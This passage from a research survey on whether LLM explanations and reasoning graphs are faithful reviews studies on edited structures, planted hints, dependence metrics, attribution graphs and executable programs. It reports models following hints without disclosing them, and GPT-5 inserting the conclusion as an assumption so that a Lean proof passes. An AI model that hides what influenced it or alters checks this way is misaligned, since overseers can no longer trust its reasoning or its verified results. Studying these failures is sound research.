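Somov and colleagues emphasize the gap between the first and last percentages, which ranges from 7 to 24 points. However, the last percentage cannot exceed the first, because it counts only answers that already qualified for the first. A more informative measure is the share of answers matching the model's own structure that also followed the edit. That share was about three-quarters for TabFact, 72% for RiceChem, 65% for AVeriTeC and 49% for CRUXEval. The structures influenced the answers, but many answers that matched the original structure did not follow the edited one.

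On CRUXEval, the largest model's output matched its own record of the program's steps 74% of the time but matched an edited record only 17% of the time. Somov and colleagues suggest that stronger models can work out the output directly from the code, which was still in the prompt. A more capable model may thus depend less on its written steps, as Lanham and colleagues also found on most of their tasks.

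Introducing an error into a correct structure usually changed the answer more reliably than correcting a faulty one. This could mean that models are easier to mislead than to correct. However, corrections were only possible where the model had got the structure wrong, and those cases may be harder.

Some of the failures occurred because the models had difficulty applying the rule. When a model only had to pass the structure to a program that applied the rule, the gap usually fell below 3 points. Telling the models to trust an edited structure over the original text gave mixed results. For one model with 8 billion parameters, the share of answers that passed both checks rose from 52% to 63% on grading but fell from 31% to 21% on fact-checking with the most forceful wording.

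Training the same model to prefer answers that followed the edits raised its grading result to 73%. On fact-checking, this training raised accuracy from 63% to 92%, but the share passing both checks fell from 31% to 29%, so the model had not come to depend more on its sub-questions.

In *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) replaced whole graphs instead of single items. The model, Qwen3.5-27B, is told which variables are correlated or independent and must decide whether a causal claim follows. It first draws a graph of the possible causes and effects, then uses it to judge the claim. The nodes are variables, so this isn't an explanation graph, but it is also an intermediate step between question and answer.

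For 192 questions, Sun and colleagues replaced a correct graph with another well-formed graph that implied the opposite answer. As a control, they changed only the order in which the correct graph listed its contents:

| What the model received | Answer followed the new graph | Answer changed after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Graph and claim | 90.1% | 1.0% |
| Graph, claim and original list of correlations | 28.1% | 3.1% |

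The first row shows that the model could read the graph and usually gave the answer it implied. The second is closer to normal use, where the model also has the original list. The new graph contradicted that list, so rejecting the graph was reasonable. Still, someone who saw only the 90.1% would greatly overestimate how much the graph controls the answer in practice.

In one full run without edits, the model's answer agreed with its own graph in 98.7% of cases where the graph was well formed. But those graphs implied the correct answer 98.4% of the time, so a model that reasoned correctly from the list without using the graphs would have agreed with them almost as often.

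Drawing a graph did help the model. Its F1 on the claims that follow was 86.5 when it drew a graph, and 77.5 when it received the same kind of causal instructions but answered directly. Writing an analysis instead of drawing a graph made it worse. Foutter and colleagues call reasoning that improves performance "functional" and distinguish it from faithful reasoning. A graph can improve answers on average without fully explaining how the model reached any one of them.

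### Planted hints

Deletion and corruption can show that a graph affects the answer, but not that the graph includes everything that affected it. Planted hints can reveal what it omits. In the two-city example, the tester could add a hint to the question saying that a professor thinks the answer is New York. If the system switches to New York and its graph doesn't mention the professor, the graph omits something that influenced the answer.

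This method comes from the other 2023 paper, by Turpin, Michael and colleagues. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they attributed suggested answers to authority figures, or arranged a prompt's worked examples so that the correct options followed a pattern. These features changed models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned them.

Later studies usually report how often a model mentions the hint when the hint has changed its answer:

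acknowledgment rate = changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all answers changed by the hint

Reasoning models, which companies train to think at length before answering, mention planted hints more often than older models but still leave many out. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that seven ordinary models rarely mentioned the hints. Reasoning models from Qwen, Google and DeepSeek did so more often, though the rate varied widely by type of hint. Young reports that another 2025 study, by Chen, Benton and colleagues, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

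Young extended that study to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and with each of six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those with a hint. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models were least likely to mention hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or to a user's opinion (53.9%).

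A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking, but in only 28.6% of the answers they presented to the user. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. A keyword search can't establish that, since a model can mention a hint without recognizing that it was decisive. An explanation graph that accompanies an answer is part of the presented text, so it too may leave out what was in the thinking.

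The exact percentages depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgment. Young reports that three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints about a user's opinion, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance. Small differences between models in such studies therefore mean little.

Researchers also disagree about whether omitting a hint makes reasoning unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that it doesn't necessarily. The paper takes cases where the model followed a hint without mentioning it and replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the chain contributed to it, and the paper counts the chain as faithful by that test.

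This is a fair objection to treating every omission as proof that the written reasoning was irrelevant. But a chain can contribute to an answer and still give a misleading reason for it. In the two-city example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to look for a lower population figure for Beijing and so answer "New York". Removing the figure would change the answer, yet the graph would not show why the model had looked for it.

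*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) combines corruption with a test of disclosure by planting the hint in the model's own thinking. In one fragment, the reason to avoid mentioning Einstein is that pseudo-scientific groups have used his name, and in another it is hatred of humans. As the title indicates, the planted reasoning affected what the models wrote, and they tended not to disclose it. A deletion or corruption test could therefore show that the thinking was faithful, while an explanation written afterwards could still omit its influence.

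### Measuring dependence between steps

Most of these tests concern the final answer, but each edge in an explanation graph also implies that one step depends on another. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) compares how the steps in a chain of thought should depend on each other, judging by their meaning, with the dependence the model shows in practice.

A large language model first turns the chain into a semantic reasoning graph. Each step in the graph has edges from its supporting steps, the smallest set of earlier steps needed to derive it. Steps with a path to the answer are "answer-reaching" and the others are "off-path". In the example of the two cities, the four facts would be answer-reaching, and a remark that Beijing hosted the 2008 Olympics would be off-path.

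Liu and colleagues then consider five views of the same chain. Each allows a step to depend on different parts of the earlier text, in addition to the question:

| View | Answer-reaching steps depend on | Off-path steps depend on | The answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | All earlier steps | All earlier steps | All steps |
| F_Y | All earlier steps | Supporting steps | All steps |
| H | Supporting steps | Supporting steps | Supporting steps |
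| H_Y | Supporting steps | Nothing earlier | Supporting steps |
| B | Nothing earlier | Nothing earlier | Nothing earlier |

Each view removes one kind of dependence from the view above it. By comparing the probabilities the model assigns to its words under neighboring views, Liu and colleagues separate supported from unsupported dependence, and dependence in answer-reaching steps from dependence in off-path steps. For any single step, or for the answer, the calculation is:

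- D1 = divergence between the probabilities with all earlier steps and those with the supporting steps only
- D2 = divergence between the probabilities with the supporting steps only and those with just the question
- unfaithfulness = D1 ÷ (D1 + D2)

The divergence used is Kullback–Leibler, which is 0 for identical probabilities and grows as they differ more. Suppose a model can answer only "Beijing" or "New York", and gives Beijing a probability of 0.60 from the question alone, 0.90 with the four facts, and 0.95 when the Olympic remark is also present. D1 is then about 0.017 and D2 about 0.226, so the unfaithfulness, which is the share of the dependence that comes from text that shouldn't matter, is about 7%. A second measure, inefficiency, is the share of all dependence that occurs in off-path steps.

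To check the first measure, Liu and colleagues gave models private information and told them not to mention it. In one condition, they supplied the model's earlier answer and said an expert considered it correct. With a Qwen model on the multi-hop dataset 2WikiMultiHopQA, this raised the unfaithfulness of the answer from 5.5% to 7.7%. When they supplied an outline of the reasoning instead, the unfaithfulness of the whole chain rose from 26.0% to 32.8%. The measure rose where expected each time, though some of the changes were small.

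More unfaithful answers tended to be more uncertain, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80 across models and datasets. But neither unfaithfulness nor inefficiency was consistently related to whether the answer was correct. Removing all the off-path steps and regenerating the answer changed accuracy by no more than half a percentage point in eight of ten comparisons.

A low unfaithfulness score doesn't rule out post hoc reasoning, because the measure divides one kind of dependence on the text by the total. Suppose the model gives Beijing a probability of 0.980 from the question alone and 0.985 after reading the four facts, and the Olympic remark makes no difference. D1 is 0, so the unfaithfulness is also 0, even though the model gave Beijing nearly all the probability before the reasoning began. The total, D1 + D2, would have to be reported alongside the score.

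The result also depends on the language model that extracts the graph. Liu and colleagues compared three extractors on mathematics problems and found that the edges they extracted matched with an average F1 between 0.92 and 0.95. This agreement makes it less likely that the scores reflect the quirks of one extractor, but all three could still misread the same step.

Training models on this basis had modest effects. Training a small Qwen model on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems raised its unfaithfulness from 17.3% to 19.8%. Adding the objective meant to reduce unfaithfulness lowered it only to 19.7%. Also removing off-path steps from the training examples lowered it to 18.3%, still above the original 17.3%.

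### Explanations that predict behavior

Other evidence is more favorable to models' explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do next. If a model explains that Beijing is larger because it has more inhabitants, an observer should be able to predict how the model would compare two other cities.

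They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on yes-or-no decisions in fields such as health, business and ethics. One task was to predict from a short description whether a patient had heart disease. A second language model saw the patient and the first model's decision, then predicted its decision about a similar patient who differed in at most two features. It made this prediction once with the first model's explanation and once without. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

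normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, the gain would be 33%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, averaged over five predictors. Explanations from other models that had made the same decision helped less, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of their own decision-making that an outside observer lacks.

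In 5–15% of cases, the explanation misled all five predictors into making the wrong prediction. For instance, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal, but it swerved when the men and women changed places.

These results are consistent with the hint studies, because an explanation can describe a model's usual criteria well and still omit an unusual influence, such as a professor's opinion. They don't show that the explanation produced the decision. Mayne and colleagues varied whether the model gave its decision or its explanation first, so some explanations came after the decision. These post hoc explanations can still contain information about how the model decides, and Lanham and colleagues likewise note that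 post hoc reasoning isn't necessarily unfaithful.

### Looking inside the model

All these methods work with a model's input or output text. An attribution graph instead traces influence between the model's internal features, which are patterns of activity that researchers can often associate with a concept. Each edge has a weight that estimates how strongly one feature contributes to another, or to the next word.

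In an explanation graph, E1 → E2 means that statement E1 supports statement E2 or makes it relevant. An edge in an attribution graph means only that activity in one part of the model affected activity in another. That effect can represent a sound inference, a mistaken association or a shortcut. The nodes of an attribution graph aren't statements that could be true or false, so the graph can't be valid or invalid as an argument.

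In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a small example of two-step reasoning in which their model Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The attribution graph had a path from "Dallas" to features for Texas and then to "Austin", as well as a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". An explanation graph with the chain Dallas → Texas → Austin would be valid but would omit the direct path. When the researchers replaced the Texas features inside the model with California features, the model answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step did affect the answer.

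Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) used attribution graphs in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* to study why models give wrong answers even when they have retrieved the right documents. They replaced part of each layer of a language model with a transcoder, a component that approximates the layer's calculation using a large set of features, of which only a few are active at a time. They then fixed the model's attention, which determines how much information passes from one word to another, at its values from the original run, so that each contribution to the chosen word can be added up. They combined the features at each word, so the nodes of the graph are words or parts of words.

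Guo and colleagues compared 500 correct and 500 wrong answers from Llama-3 8B on each of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Graphs for correct answers had longer paths and more connections, and influence was less concentrated in a single node. The model also used its middle layers more when it was right. In a test that mixed relevant and distracting passages, wrong answers tended to come from evidence that only superficially resembled the question, and the question had little continuing influence. They report that strengthening the question's influence reduced errors.

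They describe some of these failures as "unfaithful", but they sorted the answers by whether another language model judged them correct. "Unfaithful" here refers to an answer that is wrong or unsupported by the evidence, not to an explanation that misrepresents the model's reasoning. A correct answer reached by a shortcut would have gone into the same group as one reached by combining two documents.

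The comparison also doesn't show that longer paths cause better answers, because wrong answers may come from harder questions, which could affect the graphs in other ways. The branching measure is also hard to interpret. Guo and colleagues define "branching" as two nodes pointing to the same third node, but later treat it as a sign that one node passes information to several others.

Tracing has more general limits. The replacement components only approximate the original model, so an edge may come from the approximation rather than the model itself. Because tracing holds attention fixed, the graph can't show why the model attended to one passage and not another, which researchers often want to know when the model has used the wrong evidence. Each graph explains only one output, and its weights are reliable only for runs close to the original. Researchers therefore need to check important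 paths by intervening in the original model, as Anthropic's researchers did with Texas and California.

To test an explanation graph this way, a researcher would have to match its statements to internal features. For the two-city graph, the researcher would find the features for Beijing's population and for New York's, change one, and check whether the answer changes. Guo and colleagues' graphs don't allow this directly, because combining the features at each word hides which concepts were active there.

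## Systems that compute the answer from the graph

When a model writes a graph and then an answer, an engineer has to test whether the answer depends on the graph. An engineer can instead design the system so that it can reach an answer only through the graph. Some researchers do this by limiting what each part of the system receives, so that no part can go straight from the question to the answer. Others have an ordinary program calculate the answer from what the model has written.

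### Separating the choice of evidence from the inference

Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, split each reasoning step between two modules, both of them language models:

- The selection module receives the question and the available facts, and picks the facts for one step.
- The inference module receives only those facts, without the question, and writes a conclusion.

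The system adds the conclusion to the available facts and repeats the cycle. This first version stopped after a fixed number of steps and returned the last conclusion as the answer.

In the two-city example, the selection module should pick E1 and E2, and the inference module should conclude from them that the capital of China has 21.886 million inhabitants. A second cycle uses E3 and E4 to get the population of the largest American city, and a third compares the two. The inference module never receives the question, so it can't work backward from it. But this also means that it might add the two populations instead of comparing them.

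When Creswell and colleagues let the selection module write out facts freely, it often made them up, so they had it score each available fact and choose the most probable one. On ten logic tasks, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the right answer 58.75% of the time with this method, 41.32% with chain of thought and 2.94% when it answered directly. The 2.94% score is weak evidence about the model's reasoning, because the same model scored 57.31% when it only had to choose from a list of possible answers.

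Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, trained separate models for the two jobs. Their selection model writes only labels, such as "sent 3", which a program replaces with the corresponding sentences. A third model, the halter, decides when to stop. Given the question and the latest conclusion, it indicates whether the question can be answered. If so, it receives the conclusion and the answer options, without the question, and picks the option closest to the conclusion. If the system reaches its step limit first, it returns "Unknown". A fourth model scores partial chains, so that the system can pursue several and keep the best.

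The system can still choose the right answer when the halter stops it before the argument is complete. Suppose it stops after the first cycle, with the conclusion that the capital of China has 21.886 million inhabitants, and the options are "the capital of China" and "the largest city in the United States". The option closest to that conclusion is "the capital of China", which is correct, although the system hasn't yet used any facts about New York.

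Creswell and Shanahan call a chain connected if every fact in it comes from the supplied text or from an earlier conclusion. They call it valid if it is connected and each conclusion follows from the facts selected for it. Using labels keeps chains connected, apart from occasional formatting errors, but Creswell and Shanahan acknowledge that nothing ensures the conclusions follow.

The selection-inference system correctly answered 72.9% of EntailmentBank questions converted to multiple choice when the text included irrelevant facts. A comparison system that used the same halter and search but had one model write whole proofs answered 76.2% correctly. It invented facts on 40% of the problems, while the selection-inference system invented none. On ProofWriter, a dataset of simple artificial rules and facts, the selection-inference system was more accurate, at 88.1% against 85.4%.

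Creswell and Shanahan also gave the systems facts that belonged to a different question. Accuracy fell from 72.4% to 9.4% for the selection-inference system without the search, and from 64.6% to 30.0% for a model that wrote a proof and then an answer. They interpret the second result as evidence that this model could answer by cheating or by chance. Chance may explain most of the 30.0%. Guessing among four options, the number in the example they print, would be right 25% of the time, and only the selection-inference system could return "Unknown" instead of guessing.

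One test on ProofWriter left out the facts and kept only general rules, so no valid proof was possible. The selection-inference system returned "Unknown" for 69.7% of the questions and answered 29.5% correctly. If both figures cover the same questions, it was right on about 97% of those it answered, far more often than if it had guessed between true and false. The paper notes that ProofWriter's rules can leak information about the answer. Restricting the inference model's input doesn't stop it from taking a rule such as "if something is cold, it is blue" and writing the second half as a conclusion, with no evidence that anything was cold, which may be what happened here.

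### Writing a program and running it

A stricter design removes the language model from the final calculation. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu and colleagues (2023) have a language model translate the question into a program, which other software then runs to get the answer. For the two cities, the program might be:

```
capital_of_china = "Beijing"
largest_us_city = "New York"
population = {"Beijing": 21886000, "New York": 8510000}
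answer = max(capital_of_china, largest_us_city, key=population.get)
```

The program is close to an explanation graph, with its variables as nodes and an edge wherever one line uses another's result. If someone changes Beijing's population to 5 million, the program returns "New York" every time. It passes this intervention test by design, regardless of what the language model may have learned about Beijing.

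Lyu and colleagues used GPT-4 and Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, to set new records on seven datasets among models given only a few examples. Their accuracy was at least 95% on six of the seven. They describe this as "a strong synergy between faithfulness and accuracy".

*Logic-LM* (2023), which uses logic solvers in a similar way, guarantees faithful reasoning only "as long as the problem formulation is correct". That condition has more to do with validity than with faithfulness. If the program misstates the question, the answer still comes from the program, but the argument is about a different question.

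### Executable graphs

In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) train small language models to write the graph itself in a form that a program can execute. Each node is either a constant, which holds a number, or an operation, which names its inputs and one of six operations such as addition or division. The program works through the nodes in order, and the value of the last one is the answer. A graph for the two cities, in millions of inhabitants, could be:

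```
[{"id": "beijing", "type": "const", "value": 21.886},
 {"id": "new_york", "type": "const", "value": 8.51},
 {"id": "difference", "type": "op", "op": "sub",
  "inputs": ["beijing", "new_york"]}]
```

The result is 13.376, and a positive number means Beijing is larger. E1 and E3 are missing because the format cannot represent the fact that Beijing is the capital of China. The model identifies the cities before it writes the first node, and the graph records only the arithmetic.

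GPT-4o wrote the reference graphs for the arithmetic problems. Senatorov and colleagues checked each graph by executing it and required the last node to be an operation. Without this rule, the last node could be a constant containing the answer, and the rest of the graph would play no part in computing it. The rule still allows a graph that ends by multiplying such a constant by 1.

The models first learned to imitate the reference graphs and then trained further with reinforcement learning. On arithmetic problems, a graph gained 2 points if it was well formed and lost 2 if it wasn't. It received 3 points if executing it gave the right answer, 1 point if the result was within 10% of that answer, and half a point if it was within 20%. It also received a point for every value it shared with the reference graph. Removing this last reward made no clear difference to accuracy in a test with one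 of the models.

An entailment tree has nothing to calculate, since the model already has its conclusion. For EntailmentBank and ProofWriter, Senatorov and colleagues therefore rewarded well-formed graphs and agreement with the gold proof:

- leaf reward = 2 × F1 of the facts used − 1
- step reward = 3 × F1 of the steps − 1.5

In the example from the section on scoring, these rewards favor the Los Angeles tree over the incomplete tree, even though the incomplete tree compares the right cities. The gold tree would earn 2.5 points, the Los Angeles tree 1.0, and the incomplete tree only 0.41. As described, the step reward also compares labels literally, so a perfect tree that dealt with New York first, and therefore called that conclusion "int1", would have only one matching step out of three.

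The table gives averages over four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning means the model reasoned in free text and earned rewards for correct answers and formatting.

| Dataset | What the score measures | Supervised graph training | Graph training with reinforcement learning | Ordinary reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K+ (altered school arithmetic) | Correct answers | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
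| iGSM (generated arithmetic) | Correct answers | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| MATH (competition problems) | Correct answers | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| EntailmentBank | Perfect trees | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| ProofWriter | Perfect proofs | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.10 |

Reinforcement learning on graphs gave better results than supervised graph training on every dataset. The graphs were also usually shorter than free-text reasoning. On iGSM, the Qwen model wrote an average of 233 tokens (words or parts of words) with graphs, compared with 1,423 with ordinary reinforcement learning. However, the comparison isn't fair on EntailmentBank and ProofWriter, because ordinary reinforcement learning never rewarded a model for matching the gold proof.

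On MATH, using graphs reduced the number of correct answers by two-thirds. Senatorov and colleagues attribute part of this drop to memorization, since a memorized prose solution is little help in writing a graph. They tested whether seeing other problems from the same dataset made a problem's text less predictable to a model, which is a sign that the model has memorized it. This was true of 26% to 71% of MATH problems, depending on the model, compared with about 15% for an older model that can't have seen them.

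Memorization is probably only part of the explanation. A graph has to be right from the first node, so a model can't try an approach, find a mistake and start again as it can in free text. For three of the four models, 71% to 76% of the errors on MATH were wrong operations or formulas, not badly formed graphs.

### The executed answer and the stated answer

To test whether the models used their own graphs, Senatorov and colleagues also trained versions that write an answer after the graph. Each output then has an executed answer, which a program calculates from the graph, and a stated answer, which the model writes.

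They first compared how often the stated answer and the answer computed from the graph were correct. After supervised training, the gap in accuracy was 1.0 percentage point on iGSM, 1.7 on MATH and 11.8 on ProofWriter. After reinforcement learning, it was 0.2, 0.4 and 3.5. This is weak evidence that the stated answers came from the graphs, because reinforcement learning gave a reward of 3 points whenever the two answers matched, whether or not they were correct.

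Stated and executed answers can also differ when their accuracy is similar. After supervised training, the Llama model's executed answers on MATH were 11.8% correct and its stated answers 15.3%, but the two matched only 35% of the time. On ProofWriter, even after reinforcement learning, three of the four models gave stated answers that were 3 to 5 points more accurate than the executed ones, so some of the stated answers must not have come from the graph.

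The intervention test is more informative. Senatorov and colleagues edited the graph, for example by replacing an operation, and asked the model for a new answer. The strict score requires the stated answer to match the original graph before the edit and the edited graph after it. Reinforcement learning raised this score from 44.0% to 48.2% on iGSM, from 21.4% to 40.2% on MATH and from 49.4% to 52.4% on ProofWriter. Senatorov and colleagues conclude that editing the graph changes the answer more reliably after this training.

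The results for individual models suggest otherwise. The last column gives the share of answers matching the original graph that also followed the edit:

| Model and dataset | Training | Matched original graph | Matched edited graph | Both | Both ÷ matched original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, iGSM | Supervised | 77% | 67% | 43% | 56% |
| Llama, iGSM | Reinforcement learning | 98% | 66% | 50% | 51% |
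| Llama, MATH | Supervised | 35% | 45% | 18% | 52% |
| Llama, MATH | Reinforcement learning | 88% | 47% | 42% | 48% |
| Qwen, iGSM | Supervised | 87% | 60% | 48% | 55% |
| Qwen, iGSM | Reinforcement learning | 90% | 65% | 48% | 53% |
| Qwen, MATH | Supervised | 54% | 52% | 30% | 56% |
| Qwen, MATH | Reinforcement learning | 69% | 54% | 38% | 55% |

The models became much better at matching their own graphs, which the training rewarded, but hardly any better at following an edited graph. Among the answers that matched the original graph, the share that also followed the edit fell slightly in all four comparisons. The rise in the strict score therefore reflects this better matching more than a new dependence on the graph.

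GSM8K+ keeps the problems of GSM8K but changes the meaning of the arithmetic signs from problem to problem, so that a + b might mean a + b − 2, and states the new meanings in the prompt. Executing the Qwen model's graphs gave the correct answer 44.3% of the time, while the answers the model stated were correct 0.2% of the time. The stated answers matched the answers to the original problems 42.0% of the time. Senatorov and colleagues conclude that the model had memorized those answers and ignored its graph.

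Another explanation is that the model used its graph but applied ordinary arithmetic. A graph with the right structure gives the new answer under the new rules and the original answer under the ordinary ones, so the two success rates should be nearly equal, as they are. Editing the graph could distinguish these explanations. If the model used ordinary arithmetic, its stated answer would change to the one ordinary arithmetic gives for the edited graph. If it relied on memory, the answer would stay the same.

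The tests check whether the graph reflects how the model that wrote it would have answered. They don't matter to a user who receives only the executed answer, because that answer always follows from the graph.

### What the design leaves open

Execution guarantees that the same graph always gives the same answer, and that other factors can affect the answer only by changing the graph. The guarantee is weaker for selection-inference, where language models draw the conclusions and match the last one to an answer option. Neither design controls how the graph gets its contents.

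One gap in the trace is that it doesn't explain the choice of premises. Creswell and colleagues describe a puzzle about a lion's color in which the text mentions both a white lion and a green one. They suggest that the reader can decide whether to trust the answer after seeing in the trace which lion the system used, but the trace doesn't show why the system chose that lion. Similarly, a professor's hint could lead the selection module to a misleading figure for Beijing, and the trace would show the figure but not the hint.

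The translation of the question can also be wrong. A model might translate "the largest city in the United States" as the largest by area, which is Sitka, Alaska, a town of fewer than 10,000 people. The program would then compare Beijing with Sitka and return "Beijing", so checking the answer wouldn't reveal the error. *FaithformBench* uses the term "silent correction" for translating an invalid step into a true formal statement. This would happen if the translator received the Los Angeles argument and substituted New York's population, and the solver would then verify an argument that the graph doesn't contain.

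Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for gaming, meaning mistranslations that help a proof succeed. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translated 303 logic problems into the proof language Lean. When the models wrote the translation and the proof together, Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming. When told to prove a particular answer, the models often reported failure instead of forcing a proof.

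Separating the two stages caused more trouble. GPT-5 was supposed to leave the finished translation unchanged while writing the proof, but it added an assumption in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues analyzed, it added the conclusion itself. For the two cities, this would mean listing "Beijing has more inhabitants than New York" among the premises. Lean would then accept a proof that doesn't use E1 to E4.

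Comparing the translation before and after the proof exposes such additions, but not errors in the original translation, where DeepSeek-R1 tended to go wrong. Errors of this kind could also go unnoticed when the two models wrote everything in one pass. DeepSeek-R1 once translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the language model checking the translations missed the error.

The model may also have settled on an answer before writing the program. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, examined 2,000 outputs from three reasoning models on scheduling, planning and logic puzzles. The prompt instructed the models to leave the solving to the program, but they did some of it themselves in 85% of their reasoning texts and wrote out a complete answer in 77%.

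Most of the programs then worked out the answer again. Of the 1,791 that ran, 163 (9%) took at least part of the answer from the earlier reasoning, and 47 just printed the earlier answer. For the two cities, such a program would be the line `answer = "Beijing"`. The program still determines the answer, but it doesn't explain it and can't correct an error. When the earlier answer was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed it was right, compared with 32% of the 84 that did their own search. When the earlier answer was right, the output didn't show which kind of program had produced it.

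A program that does its own search can still repeat a misunderstanding from the reasoning before it. Of those 84 programs, 37 gave the same wrong answer as that reasoning, perhaps because the model had misread the problem both times.

Amonkar and colleagues found that an effective remedy was to replace the values in the problem with placeholders and supply the real ones only when the program runs. On two scheduling datasets, this removed 97% of the solving from the reasoning without reducing accuracy. Warnings in the prompt removed only about a quarter, measured as a share of the text. In the two-city example, the model would write a program that compares the populations of City1 and City2 without being given their names, so it couldn't favor Beijing. This works when the values are already available. In multi-hop questions, finding them is much of the task, and whatever model reads the documents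 will encounter the name Beijing.

Finally, a language model can use knowledge that the graph doesn't show. If the selection module picks only E1 and E3, the inference module receives only the facts that Beijing is the capital of China and New York is the largest American city. It might still conclude that Beijing has more inhabitants, because it learned the populations in training. The chain is connected and the conclusion is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the selected facts. This also happens in an executable graph when the model sets a constant to a figure from memory. The calculation is exact, but the graph doesn't show whether the figure came from E2 or from memory.

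Excluding such knowledge can make a system less accurate. *Know Your Limits* (2026), which compares language models with logic solvers on legal reasoning, reports that the language models were more accurate partly because they relied on assumptions missing from the text. The solver often found that a conclusion didn't follow, because the translation lacked an assumption needed to connect the premises to it. Even when the prompt asked for such assumptions, the models didn't state them consistently. The two-city argument also assumes that the populations in E2 and E4 were counted in the same way and at about the same time. Most readers would accept this without noticing, but a strict solver couldn't reach the conclusion unless the assumption was stated.

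## What people can check with a graph

A person might use an explanation graph to find a faulty step, decide whether to rely on an answer, or predict what the system will do next. People can also like a graph that helps with none of these. ReasonGraphQA (Zhu and colleagues) and EntailmentBank (Dalvi and colleagues) express the hope that graphs will help users find errors and debug systems, but neither tests this with users. ReasonGraphQA uses human judges only to check its data and to measure how well people can do the task. EntailmentBank deliberately separates the correctness of a derivation from its usefulness to a reader, and leaves usefulness for later work.

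### Inspecting the Los Angeles graph

The two-city graph with the Los Angeles error shows what a reader could hope to find:

- Q → E1 → E2 → A
- Q → E3 → E6 → A

E3 identifies New York as the largest city in the United States, E6 gives the population of Los Angeles as about 3.9 million, and the answer is Beijing.

A careful reader can catch the main error without looking anything up, because the second chain switches cities between E3 and E6. The reader can also infer that New York, as the largest American city, has more than 3.9 million inhabitants. But the graph doesn't rule out New York having more than Beijing's 21.886 million, so the argument fails. The answer is still right, so it would be a mistake to reject it because of the bad argument.

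To settle the question, the reader needs outside sources to find New York's population, check the figure for Beijing, and find out whether the two figures cover comparable areas. If E6 had instead been "New York has 3.9 million inhabitants," the number would be just as wrong for the purpose, but the chain would read smoothly, and only someone who knew or looked up the real figure would notice the error.

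People cannot tell by reading these sentences whether the system used them or took a shortcut, such as comparing the populations of the two countries.

### Whether the evidence is enough to answer

Inoue and colleagues checked whether the triples in R4C contain enough information to answer the questions. They showed crowd workers a question and one set of triples, and asked whether the workers could answer from the triples alone. Three workers judged each of 7,623 sets. The majority said "yes" for 95.2% of the sets, "likely" for 2.2% and "no" for 1.3%, and there was no majority for the remaining 1.3%.

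The workers' agreement score was only 0.263, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. When nearly everyone says "yes", chance agreement is high, so a few disagreements lower the score a lot. Still, the workers evidently had trouble agreeing on which sets failed. Inoue and colleagues then dropped 332 of the 2,541 questions, apparently because at least one of the three sets for each had failed.

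The workers reported whether they could answer but didn't have to give an answer, so some may have been confident and wrong. The triples also came from people who had answered correctly. The result therefore suggests that good explanations contain enough evidence, but it doesn't show whether readers would notice a bad one.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers to accept or reject a question-answering system's answers. The questions came from real Google searches, and the answers came from Wikipedia. Each worker saw or heard 40 questions. Half the answers were wrong, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Workers earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one.

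Each of the seven conditions had 75 workers. All the conditions with evidence also included the system's confidence and the title of the Wikipedia article.

| What the workers received | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Answer only, spoken | 57.2% |
| Answer and confidence, spoken | 68.1% |
| Paragraph of evidence, spoken | 70.4% |
| Summary of the evidence, spoken | 71.3% |
| Sentence of evidence, spoken | 75.6% |
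| Sentence of evidence, on screen | 74.7% |
| Paragraph of evidence, on screen | 77.6% |

Evidence helped workers judge answers. With a paragraph of evidence on screen, they accepted 30% of the wrong answers, compared with 40% when they heard only the answer and the confidence. The figures imply that they also accepted about 85% of the right answers, up from about 76%. But no condition showed the confidence on screen without evidence, so part of the gain may come from reading instead of listening. González and colleagues had also removed questions where the answer was right but the evidence didn't justify it, which makes evidence look more reliable than it would be in normal use.

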